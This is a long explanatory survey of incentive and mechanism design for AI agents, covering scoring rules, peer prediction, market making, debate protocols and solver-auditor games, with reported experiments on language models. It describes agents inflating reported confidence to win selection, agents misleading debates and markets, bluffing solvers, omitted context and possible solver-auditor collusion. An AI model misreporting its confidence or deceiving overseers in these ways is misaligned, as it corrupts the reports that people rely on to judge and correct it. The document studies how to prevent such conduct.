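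Hanson adds that scoring rules give agents a reason to acquire information. An agent that considers two possible faults equally likely expects a Brier score of 0.75. If reading the logs will move its probability for one of them to either 0.9 or 0.1, it expects a score of 0.91 after reading them. If the designer multiplies the score by a weight *η*, the agent gains from reading whenever the effort lowers its utility by less than 0.16*η*. A proper score can thus address some moral hazard as well as dishonest reports, but somebody must eventually find out the truth. When nobody can, peer prediction scores an agent against other agents' reports.

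### When confidence also decides who gets a place

A proper score guarantees honesty only if the agent has no other interest in its report. But many systems use reported confidence to decide whose work receives further attention, computing time or influence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when agents value being selected.

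Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 0.60 probability of being right, and the cutoff for a place is 0.65. Overstating by *d* = 0.05 lowers its expected score by 0.0025*η*. If the place is worth *b*, the agent gains by overstating whenever *b* > *ηd*². With *b* = 1, the designer needs a weight *η* of at least 400 to keep this agent honest. An agent with a belief of 0.64 would require a weight of at least 10,000. No finite weight works in every case, because the benefit of crossing the cutoff stays the same as the gap narrows, while the penalty shrinks with the square of the gap.

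The partisan in the fault example poses the same problem. It has to lower its report from 0.4 to about 0.2 to make the group choose B. By doing so, it loses 0.04*η* and gains 1. A weight above 25 would keep it honest, but only because the other reports happen to leave the average some way above one half.

### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment that deals with the cutoff directly. Their platform values each place at some amount *x*, multiplies it by the report of the agent that would fill it, and chooses the arrangement with the highest total. It then pays each agent

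*T* = −*G* − *p* + (*z*/*ε*)[*xy* + *ηS*(*r*, *y*)].

*G* is the benefit the agent gets from its place, so subtracting it cancels the direct reason to exaggerate. In 2011, Boutilier proposed *compensated proper scoring*, a rule that contains only this offset and the proper score.

The *pivot charge* *p* is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment for what the other agents lose through this one's presence. If there is a single place with *x* = 1 and the best rival reports 0.65, an agent that takes the place pays 0.65. It receives *x* if its answer proves right (the term *xy*). An agent that believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being right therefore expects to receive 0.60, like a bidder who pays 0.65 for an item worth 0.60 to her.

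Because checking answers is expensive, the platform audits each agent with probability *ε* and sets *z* to 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *ε* keeps the expected payment the same as if it audited every agent. At an audit rate of 0.3, for example, an audited agent receives 3.33 times the amount in the square brackets, and an unaudited one receives none of it. The platform chooses which agents to audit after the reports are in, and it can choose agents that didn't get a place.

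The proper score *S* is still necessary because the other terms only tie an agent's payoff to who gets a place. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without affecting its payoff. With the score added, 0.165 became its only best report.

The following table gives the expected payoffs in the example when one place is worth 1 to the agent, *η* = 1, and this agent wins ties.

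| Part of the payoff | Reports 0.60, no place | Reports 0.65, gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the place | 0 | 1 |
| Offset | 0 | −1 |
| Pivot charge | 0 | −0.65 |
| Credit for a correct answer | 0 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.7575 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.7075 |

With plain scoring, which has no offset, pivot charge or credit, overstating would have raised the agent's payoff from 0.76 to 1.7575. With compensated scoring, overstating would have lowered the payoff to 0.7575.

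Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that only the honest report maximises an agent's expected payoff, whatever the agent believes and whatever the others report. With the Brier score, any other report *r* lowers that payoff by at least *η*(*r* − *q*)². The proof combines two earlier arguments. Apart from the score, the agent's expected payoff is the same as in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, so no report does better than the honest one. The score then makes the honest report strictly better than any other that leads to the same arrangement.

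The guarantee is weaker for an agent that calculates imprecisely. If its report earns within *δ* of the maximum, the reported probability may be off by up to the square root of *δ*/*η*. At *η* = 1, an agent that earns only 0.01 less than the maximum may misstate its probability by 0.1.

The theorem also rests on several assumptions. Agents finish their work before they report, so the theorem doesn't cover the effort they put into the answer. They care about average payoffs, not risk, and consider only the current round. The value of a group of answers is the sum of the values of the individual answers, which rules out duplicates and answers that complement each other. Zhou and colleagues also don't consider collusion or require the payments to balance.

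The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the platform knows exactly what a place is worth. Suppose the platform offsets only 0.95 of a benefit that is really 1, so the agent in the table would gain 0.05 by overstating. With the pivot charge, the agent would also lose 0.0525, so it would just remain honest. Under compensated scoring, it would lose only 0.0025, so it would overstate. An agent with a belief of 0.64 would overstate under either rule. In a simulation with 5% errors in the assumed benefit, the platform chose the same arrangement as under honest reports in 46.5% of queries with the pivot charge and in about 15% without it.

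### Experiments on the mechanism

Zhou and colleagues tested the problem and the proposed solution on 200 web-search queries. Six agents, two each running on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places per query. A program froze each agent's answer, its evidence and the confidence it first stated. It then announced a payoff rule and asked the agent for its confidence again. A control condition repeated the question with no reward, to measure how much stated confidence varies when an agent is asked twice.

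When the only reward was the benefit of a place, reported confidence rose by 0.218 relative to the control (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the agents that started below the cutoff, 95.8% reported high enough confidence to cross it. Adding the Brier score to the reward cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

In another experiment, each agent could call a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The calculator didn't mark the best one, and the agent still chose what to report.

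| Payoff rule | Average distance from first stated confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same places as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calculator: no reward | 0.185 | 0% | – |
| No calculator: place only | 0.387 | 95.8% | – |
| No calculator: place and Brier score | 0.225 | 51.6% | – |
| Calculator: place and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Calculator: compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
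| Calculator: audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Plain scoring may have kept some agents honest only because they hadn't worked out that lying would raise their payoff. Zhou and colleagues set both the benefit of a place and the score weight to 1, so a misreport could never lower an agent's expected score by more than a place was worth. Any agent that could reach the cutoff would have gained by crossing it, and the agents that stayed below gave up part of their payoff. More agents crossed it when they had a calculator, as one would expect if this explanation is right, but those agents also saw their rivals' reports, so the calculator may not account for the whole increase.

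With the calculator, both rules that offset the benefit almost eliminated exaggeration, and the simpler one, compensated scoring, did better on most measures. It produced the honest choice of places 7 percentage points more often (confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5), and agents chose a payoff-maximising report in 93.7% of cases, against 86.7% under the audited pivot rule. Reports were slightly more accurate under the audited pivot rule, with an average squared error of 0.403 against 0.412, and fewer agents crossed the cutoff.

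Because the calculator displayed the answer, these results mainly show that the models could find and choose a high number in a table. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either compensated rule without the calculator. They also measured honesty against the confidence an agent first stated. That standard is unsteady, since agents in the control condition moved from it by 0.185 on average with no incentive.

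The pivot charge has a clearer advantage when agents misjudge their payoffs. Zhou and colleagues had a program choose reports from payoff estimates with random errors of 0.05. The errors changed who got a place in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the pivot rule. Raising the weight on the compensated score to 8 made the two rules comparable, but under random audits it also multiplied the scoring part of the payment variance by 64. A designer whose agents can calculate payoffs exactly has little reason to add the pivot charge.

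Rare audits make payments more variable. In the search task, payments varied 15.4 times as much at an audit rate of 0.1 as under full auditing, and the platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. This variation is harmless in the theory, where agents care only about their average payment, but it could matter a great deal for an operator who retires an agent after a few bad rounds.

In another of their tests, which resembles the fault example, six specialist agents investigated 50 database failures and a coordinator passed on two of their diagnoses for further attention. A program, not the models, chose the most profitable report for each specialist. The two diagnoses met the benchmark's success criterion in 62.7% of incidents with plain scoring and 90.7% with the audited pivot rule. These figures measure how much harm profitable misreporting could do, and how much of it the payments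 could prevent, if every agent maximised its payoff.

Honest reports are only as useful as the beliefs behind them. When Zhou and colleagues let the search agents adjust their confidence by collaborating first, the average squared error of their beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but a standard measure of the quality of the selected results also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. The revised beliefs were closer to the truth on average but distinguished less well between better and worse answers to the same query, a problem that paying for honesty cannot fix.

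### Rewarding each message for improving the forecast

Scoring agents separately also leaves the designer with several probabilities to combine. Hanson's *market scoring rule* avoids this by giving the group a single forecast that any agent may change. Once the truth is known, an agent that moved the forecast from *r*ₜ₋₁ to *r*ₜ receives *S*(*r*ₜ, *y*) − *S*(*r*ₜ₋₁, *y*), which is negative if the change made the forecast worse. The agent can't change the previous report, so it maximises its payment by maximising its own score, and a proper score makes honest reporting the best way to do that.

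Suppose the three investigators use this rule with the Brier score, start from 0.5, and are all honest. The first moves the forecast to 0.9, the second adds its own evidence and moves it to 0.857, and the third brings it to 0.8.

| Change in the forecast for A | Payment if A is the fault | Payment if B is the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.240 | −0.560 |
| Second agent: 0.9 to 0.857 | −0.010 | 0.075 |
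| Third agent: 0.857 to 0.8 | −0.020 | 0.095 |
| Total paid by the designer | 0.210 | −0.390 |

If an agent moves the forecast to its true belief, its expected reward is the square of the change, by the formula for the expected Brier score. The expected reward is 0.16 for the first agent and about 0.003 for the third. An agent that repeats what the group already knows earns nothing. In total, the designer pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts, which can't exceed 0.25 here however many agents take part.

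A market scoring rule doesn't remove outside interests, so the partisan still has a reason to distort the final forecast if it determines which fault the group blames. An agent that speaks more than once could also bluff by pushing the forecast the wrong way, letting the others build on its false report, and correcting it later to gain a higher score. Whether bluffing raises its score depends on how the agents' evidence is related. If their signals are independent given the true answer, as the three sets of logs are, telling the truth immediately is an equilibrium in a market with a fixed number of turns. It may not be an equilibrium if the signals are related in other ways.

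Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) adapts the idea to questions whose true answers will never be revealed. One model, the market maker, predicts what a human will believe at the end of the discussion. Another, the trader, supplies arguments and is trained to move that prediction as far as possible. The process stops when the prediction no longer changes. If all goes well, the market maker then predicts what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger acknowledges that a false argument may be more persuasive to the human than a true one. The trader must also be *myopic*, which means it maximizes only its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could get more reward by releasing its information in small pieces.

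A myopic buyer can reward misleading half-truths. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, an event has a prior probability of 0.1. A claim raises it to 0.4, but the claim together with its context raises it only to 0.2. If the buyer pays immediately for the improvement she thinks she has received, measured by the Brier score, she pays 0.09 for the claim alone and 0.01 for the claim with its context, so the seller leaves the context out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reach the same conclusion with the logarithmic score.

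They propose delaying the rewards until no agent has anything to add, then valuing each message in light of all the others. If one agent makes the bare claim and another supplies the context, the final belief is 0.2. Measured against that belief, the claim made the forecast worse and earns −0.03, while the context earns 0.04. An agent that gives both at the outset earns 0.01, so omitting the context no longer increases its reward. They prove that in equilibrium the first agent says something that no later agent can profitably add to, and the rest stay silent. But what it says need not be the most useful thing it knows. If a correct claim has a misleading rebuttal that takes little effort and a defence that takes a lot, the first agent will not make the claim.

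Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making on existing models. A market maker stated a probability and its reasons, and a trader running on the same model wrote an argument intended to shift the probability as much as possible. They repeated this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the market maker had stated ten. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first answers. The GPT and Llama families improved by 2.7 and 5.0 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and changed by between −1 and 2 points on the rest. Some models did worse, including GPT-OSS-20B on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate,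 although in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point.

Despite the name, no model in this experiment received a score. The trader was prompted to move the probability, and neither model was trained on the result. The gains may therefore come from the procedure, in which a model must reconsider its answer in light of objections.

A later experiment by much of the same team used a real market scoring rule. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to bet on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. Accurate agents grew richer and could place larger bets on later questions. The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, largely because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. A fixed formula turned each agent's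 stated confidence into a bet, so the experiment tested how well a market combines beliefs more than whether the prospect of profit made the agents honest.

When nine of the ten agents were honest, debate scored 74.0% and the market 67.6%. When nine of the ten were instructed to mislead, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. To overturn a confident forecast in a market, an agent has to buy shares at a price that rises with each one, whereas in a debate it only needs to be persuasive.

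## Scoring agents against each other when answers cannot be checked

A proper scoring rule can reward the three investigators only after somebody finds out which fault brought the service down. For many questions, nobody ever finds the answer, or finding it takes more effort than it is worth. The designer can then use only the agents' own messages. One option is *peer prediction*, which scores an agent's report by how well it predicts what other agents report. Another is to give two agents opposing roles and have a judge check one small part of what they say.

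### Why agreement is a bad reward

Suppose a designer pays two agents whenever their reports match. An example from Bergemann and colleagues shows what goes wrong. The true state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one agent has type L and the other has type H, and each is equally likely to be the L. An agent of type L is therefore certain that its peer is H. An agent of type H assigns a probability of 2/3 to its peer being H, because both agents are H half of the time, while this agent is H and its peer is L only a quarter of the time.

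An agent that sees L and reports it never matches an honest peer, so it earns nothing, whereas reporting H would always earn it the reward. If both agents always report H, they always match and the designer learns nothing about the state. The rule penalises agents for reporting L, the only signal that settles the question, since it proves that the state is 0.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a fix in 2005, with online reviewers in mind. The designer treats each report as a prediction of the peer's report and applies a proper scoring rule to that prediction. In the example, the designer reads a report of H as a prediction that the peer will report H with probability 2/3, and a report of L as a prediction that the peer will certainly report H. Bergemann and colleagues use a quadratic score, which for two outcomes is twice the Brier score minus 1.

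| Agent's report | Implied probability that the peer reports H | Score if the peer reports H | Score if the peer reports L |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the peer is honest. An agent of type H then expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent of type L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types expect 2/9 more from reporting honestly, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

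In another equilibrium, the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H, whatever their types. They score 1 and 1/9, respectively. Neither can do better by changing its own reports, and the designer again learns nothing.

The same method works on the partisan in the fault example, but the score needs a larger weight. Suppose the designer scores the partisan, who is the second agent, against the first agent, whose logs point to the true fault nine times out of ten. The partisan gives A a probability of 0.4, so it expects the first agent's logs to point to A with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Lowering its report by *d* lowers the implied prediction about those logs by 0.8*d*, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.64*d*². If the designer could check the truth, the score would worsen by *d*². The partisan has to lower its report by about 0.2 to make the group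 blame the network. A weight of 25 on the score was enough to deter this when the truth came out later, but peer scoring needs a weight of about 39. If the first agent's logs were right only six times out of ten, the weight would have to be 625.

These calculations require the designer to know what each type of agent believes about its peers. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* of 2004 gets those beliefs from the respondents. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The score rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, and 40% do, a yes adds about ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 to the score and a no adds about ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Honest answers have a higher expected score because respondents treat their own opinion as evidence of what others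 think, so people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does. This guarantee requires many respondents who share the same prior beliefs.

### Honest reports and obedient actions

Agents often take actions in addition to reporting. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, each agent also chooses an action, 0 or 1. The human wants both actions to match the state, but each agent gains 1 from action 1 and nothing from action 0. Without a mechanism, both choose action 1 and are wrong half the time.

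The mechanism recommends action 1 if both agents report H and action 0 otherwise. If both agents follow the recommendation, each receives its peer score minus whatever it gained from its action, so it has no reason to prefer action 1. If either disobeys, both receive a reward of minus infinity. In equilibrium, both agents report honestly and obey, and the human always gets the right actions.

Bergemann and colleagues' version of the revelation principle for several agents supports this design. In their version, an agent's type includes its beliefs about the others' aims and capabilities, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. A direct mechanism collects every agent's type at once and privately sends each agent a plan for what to do after each signal it might still receive. In the fault example, the third agent's plan could be "restart the database if the connection test succeeds, and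 otherwise replace the router". The mechanism is incentive-compatible if no agent can gain by lying, disobeying, or both. As in the basic principle, incentive-compatible direct mechanisms can match any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism in the model, which allows only one round of communication before the agents act.

Bergemann and colleagues show that, in theory, a designer can use peer scores to get agents to follow any rule that assigns them actions they can carry out. They assume that there are a finite number of types and that any two types of an agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. If an agent pretends to be another type, its expected score falls by *Λ* times the squared distance between the two types' beliefs, where *Λ* is the weight on the score. The agent can gain at most a fixed amount *M* from pretending, so the designer can choose *Λ* large enough that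 the loss outweighs any gain.

The weight needed depends on how much the beliefs differ. In the two-type example the squared distance is 2/9, so if a lie could gain an agent at most 1, a weight of 4.5 would be enough. If the two types' beliefs about their peer differed by just one percentage point, the weight would have to be 5,000. Bergemann and colleagues argue that such rewards are easier to give to AI agents than to people, because raising a number in training need not cost any money. However, training cannot literally use a reward of minus infinity, and a very large penalty does not necessarily have a proportionally large effect on a model's behaviour.

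The designer must also know every type's beliefs exactly. Morris told MIT Technology Review that AI agents understand very well what other AI agents can achieve, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026). That makes it more plausible that an agent could predict its peers, but the designer still has to know what the agent would predict. The condition that beliefs differ also rules out the important case where the designer doesn't know whether the second investigator is a partisan. The two possible types have the same logs and the same beliefs about the other agents and differ only in what they want, so a peer score can't separate them. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and suggest it might motivate mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of beliefs.

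### Using disagreement to correct opposite biases

A designer can also make one agent's reward depend on another agent's action. Suppose two agents both know that the right value of a quantity is 10, but the human doesn't. The first agent prefers an answer that is 2 too high, and the second prefers one that is 2 too low. Each loses the square of the distance between its answer and the one it prefers, so without rewards they answer 12 and 8. The human knows the biases are equal and opposite but doesn't know their size.

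In this case, a penalty for disagreement is enough. If the designer penalizes each agent by 4.5 times the squared difference between their answers, they answer 10.2 and 9.8 in equilibrium, and the sum of their squared errors falls from 8 to 0.08. A large enough penalty brings both answers as close to 10 as the designer wants.

The same penalty fails if the biases differ in size. With biases of +2 and −1, a heavy penalty pulls both agents towards 10.5. Bergemann and colleagues show how to correct this if the designer knows what the second agent's bias is for each possible bias of the first, and if one bias always falls as the other rises. Suppose the second agent's bias is always half the size of the first's and in the opposite direction. The designer can choose rewards that make the gap between the answers one tenth of the difference between the biases. If the first agent's answer is 0.3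 higher than the second's, the biases differ by 3, so they must be +2 and −1. The rewards for that gap offset exactly those biases, and the agents answer 10.15 and 9.85. They still answer simultaneously, because the designer sets the reward for every possible gap in advance.

The method depends on the designer knowing how the biases are related. If every combination of biases is possible, the gap between the agents' answers no longer identifies them, and Bergemann and colleagues leave open which rewards are best in that case. If the two agents have the same bias, as copies of one model might, their answers don't differ, so the gap can't be used to identify the bias.

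### Two tests on language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of peer scoring that doesn't require the designer to know anyone's beliefs. A generator model answers questions, and several discriminator models, each run on a different base model, label each answer as correct or incorrect. An earlier system, the consensus game, rewarded a generator and a single discriminator for agreeing. Chen and colleagues object that a discriminator can then gain by endorsing an error it has spotted.

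One method compares the labels that two discriminators give over a whole batch of answers. It splits the batch into two parts and computes a determinant for each. With two labels, the determinant is the number of answers both call correct times the number both call incorrect, minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The payment is the product of the two determinants. Suppose each part contains two right answers and two wrong ones. Two accurate, honest discriminators get a determinant of 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 in each part and a payment of 16. If one of them labels one wrong answer correct, one determinant falls to 2 and the payment to 8. If both label everything correct, they agree every time, but both determinants are 0 and so is the payment.

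Chen and colleagues prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, honest labelling is a dominant strategy if there are at least two discriminators and four answers. But a discriminator that reverses every label gets a determinant of −4 in each part, and the product is 16 again, so consistent reversal earns the same payment as consistent honesty. Chen and colleagues limit the discriminators to strategies close to a reference strategy, such as truthful reporting, which would exclude the reversal. In practice, then, their method needs models that are already fairly honest.

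The discriminators don't have to understand the payment, because an algorithm raises the probability of labels that earned more and lowers the probability of the rest, without retraining the models. The generator earns a reward when its output matches the discriminators' majority. On question sets including ARC, MMLU and GPQA, which test scientific and general knowledge, Chen and colleagues report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods. Models with around 7 billion parameters matched or beat models with around 65 billion. Some of this improvement may come from pooling the judgments of several different models, which would help even without payments.

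In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) handle free-text answers by having a language model make the predictions. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is the change in the natural log of that probability. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the source gains ln 2.5 = 0.92, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. Participants take turns in both roles. The expert's own predictions are scored with a proper scoring rule.

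The expert needs only to recognise how one answer bears on another, so it doesn't have to know the right answer. A good source can score well even when the target is wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, whereas a confused answer is little help in predicting what a better-informed participant will write.

If all participants and experts share a *common prior*, meaning the same initial beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. Qiu and colleagues regard the common prior as the biggest obstacle to using the method, because developers may train models on different data. They instead assume a large and varied pool of agents whose priors are drawn independently from the same distribution, and they limit how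 much beliefs can vary. Under these conditions, it is no longer worthwhile to tailor a lie to particular experts' beliefs, and honesty becomes an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount *ε* by departing from honesty.

The pool may have to be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, both of the theorem's limits on variation equal 1, and the designer wants 95% confidence that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The formula gives 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and ordinary agent systems are far smaller.

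In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants. They ranked the answers by peer-prediction score, made 120,000 pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, and trained a model to prefer the high-scoring one. Malicious fine-tuning had made this model less truthful, and the new training recovered most of the loss. The expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training, but its scores worked better as a reward than the verdicts of a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

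They also tested how well the scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones, using questions from 85 domains and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

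This is good evidence that the scores can pick out truthful answers without a strong judge. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because Qiu and colleagues selected the high-scoring answers and trained a model on them, so no participant had to work out that honesty would earn a higher score. Under the theory, the scores can also be misleading if most participants give the same false answer, because their answers would then predict one another.

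### Debate before a judge as a zero-sum game

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a different way to supervise answers that are too hard to check. Two AI agents argue about an answer, and a human decides who wins. The method has little in common with the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues, in which no agent gains at another's expense.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) models debate as a *zero-sum* game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Agent A answers a yes-or-no question and exchanges messages with agent B. A fixed procedure, which can consult human judgment, then turns the exchange into a score between −1 and 1. A receives this score and B receives its negative. The protocol succeeds if A answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium.

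The judge has little to check because each step of the debate narrows the dispute. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, A has written a large change to a program and B looks for flaws. B says that one function returns a wrong value. A defends the function by tracing through it, and B disputes a single step, which calls a library. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can settle this by checking a version number, without having read the program. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate runs for six steps, the judge checks only one of a million final subclaims.

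Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can decide far harder problems by watching such a debate, if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Debate between real agents is vulnerable to the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know it exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments. A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge, but this loses most of debate's efficiency advantage.

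Prover–estimator debate instead has a prover, Alice, split her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to state the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw where neither of them can find it, Bob can assign low probabilities to all the subclaims, and Alice can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong. Bob needs an amount of computation comparable to Alice's.

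The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose a claim depends on 100 independent subclaims, all of which must be true. If Bob gives each a probability of 0.98, the claim gets only 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that Alice can find at least one *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. If she can't, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

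The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is also weaker than a dominant-strategy guarantee. It holds on average over a set of questions, and only in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Bob has a winning strategy against each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but he may need a different one for each.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for the next step.

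In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from the two thirds she cited, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misdescribed one. If Alice had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can object to an argument this fragile without finding an error in it.

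If Bob has a 1/4 chance of succeeding at each step of a three-step debate, he catches a lie with probability 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises his chance of catching it at least once to 99%. Checking every final subclaim would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters on every individual question. If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob wins with overwhelming probability by following the protocol. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers one question at a time, so a substantially better protocol would have to use some structure in how people judge.

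The theory treats human judgment as a black box and defines the right answer to a large question by the judgments people would make on the small ones, so its guarantee does not protect against errors in those judgments. Training already uses related methods without such guarantees. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

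### Solvers and auditors

A full debate over every answer would take a lot of resources. Elad Hazan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues propose a less demanding first stage, in which a solver answers and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. Only a challenge leads to a debate or some other demanding procedure. Their paper, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), bases the idea on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

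Suppose the solver gets 1 for a good answer or an unaudited one, and −1 for a bad answer that the auditor catches. Bluffing with a bad answer earns it an extra 0.4, perhaps because earlier training rewarded confident answers. The solver then does better to give a good answer if the chance of an audit is above 0.4/2 = 0.2. The auditor gets 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.5 for a false alarm (auditing a good answer) and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing is worthwhile only if the solver gives good answers less than (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 60% of the time. In the only equilibrium, the solver gives good answers 60% of the time and the auditor audits 20% of the time.

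A harsher penalty doesn't make this solver behave well more often. If the penalty for a bad answer rises from −1 to −3, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 10%, and the solver still behaves well 60% of the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 3 increases that share to 83%.

The designer ideally wants a solver that always behaves well and an auditor that never has to audit. That can't be an equilibrium, because a solver that is never audited gains by bluffing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Models adjust gradually, so a program that keeps switching between reward schemes may keep them near a point they would leave under fixed rewards.

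The test used a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor either abstained or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. A controller chose among eight reward schemes, favouring those that had produced good results on separate tasks. During training with the controller, the share of all tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone.

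On 400 new tasks from LiveCodeBench, the solver submitted wrong programs for 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under a fixed right-or-wrong reward. Some of this reduction came from abstaining much more often, and the solver solved fewer tasks overall. It did worse than the original model on the designers' own measure of value. Agarwal and colleagues ran each variant only once, so chance may explain part of the differences.

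Hazan's post *alignment as equilibrium design* (2026) uses "incentives" to mean that training makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, without implying that a model weighs up rewards. This partly answers Helen Qu of the Flatiron Institute, who questioned whether AI models will respond to incentives at all, according to Newsroom America. The post assumes that solvers and auditors don't collude. To address the risk that they do, Hazan proposes rewarding auditors well and auditing them too.

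A commenter on the post made the more basic objection that many methods work if a reliable procedure, even a resource-intensive one, can settle disputes. Without one, the commenter argued, developers need models that behave well even when nobody can check. The coding experiment can't resolve this objection, because it used ready-made tests to establish whether each program was right. For questions without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a debate or a judge, but either may reach a wrong verdict.

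## The case for designing the procedure and leaving rewards aside

Scoring rules, audits and payments are remedies for agents that could gain by misleading the designer. When one developer starts three copies of a model, gives them the same task and uses only the group's final answer, no copy has an obvious reason to make a false report. If the group still gets the answer wrong, it is more likely that one agent failed to mention a decisive log line, or that the others misread it, than that an agent lied. On this view, the agents already report honestly, so designers should work on who sees what, who speaks when and how the group decides instead of rewarding honesty.

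### The economic theory of teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory for this case between 1955 and 1972. A *team* is a group whose members share one payoff but hold different information. *Team problems and stochastic programming* (2025) formalises this as maximising a common objective when each member's choice can depend only on what that member observes. The designer picks a strategy *s*ᵢ for each agent to maximise the expected payoff *u*(*s*₁(*t*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ), *θ*), where *t*ᵢ is what agent *i* has observed and *θ* is the true state of the world.

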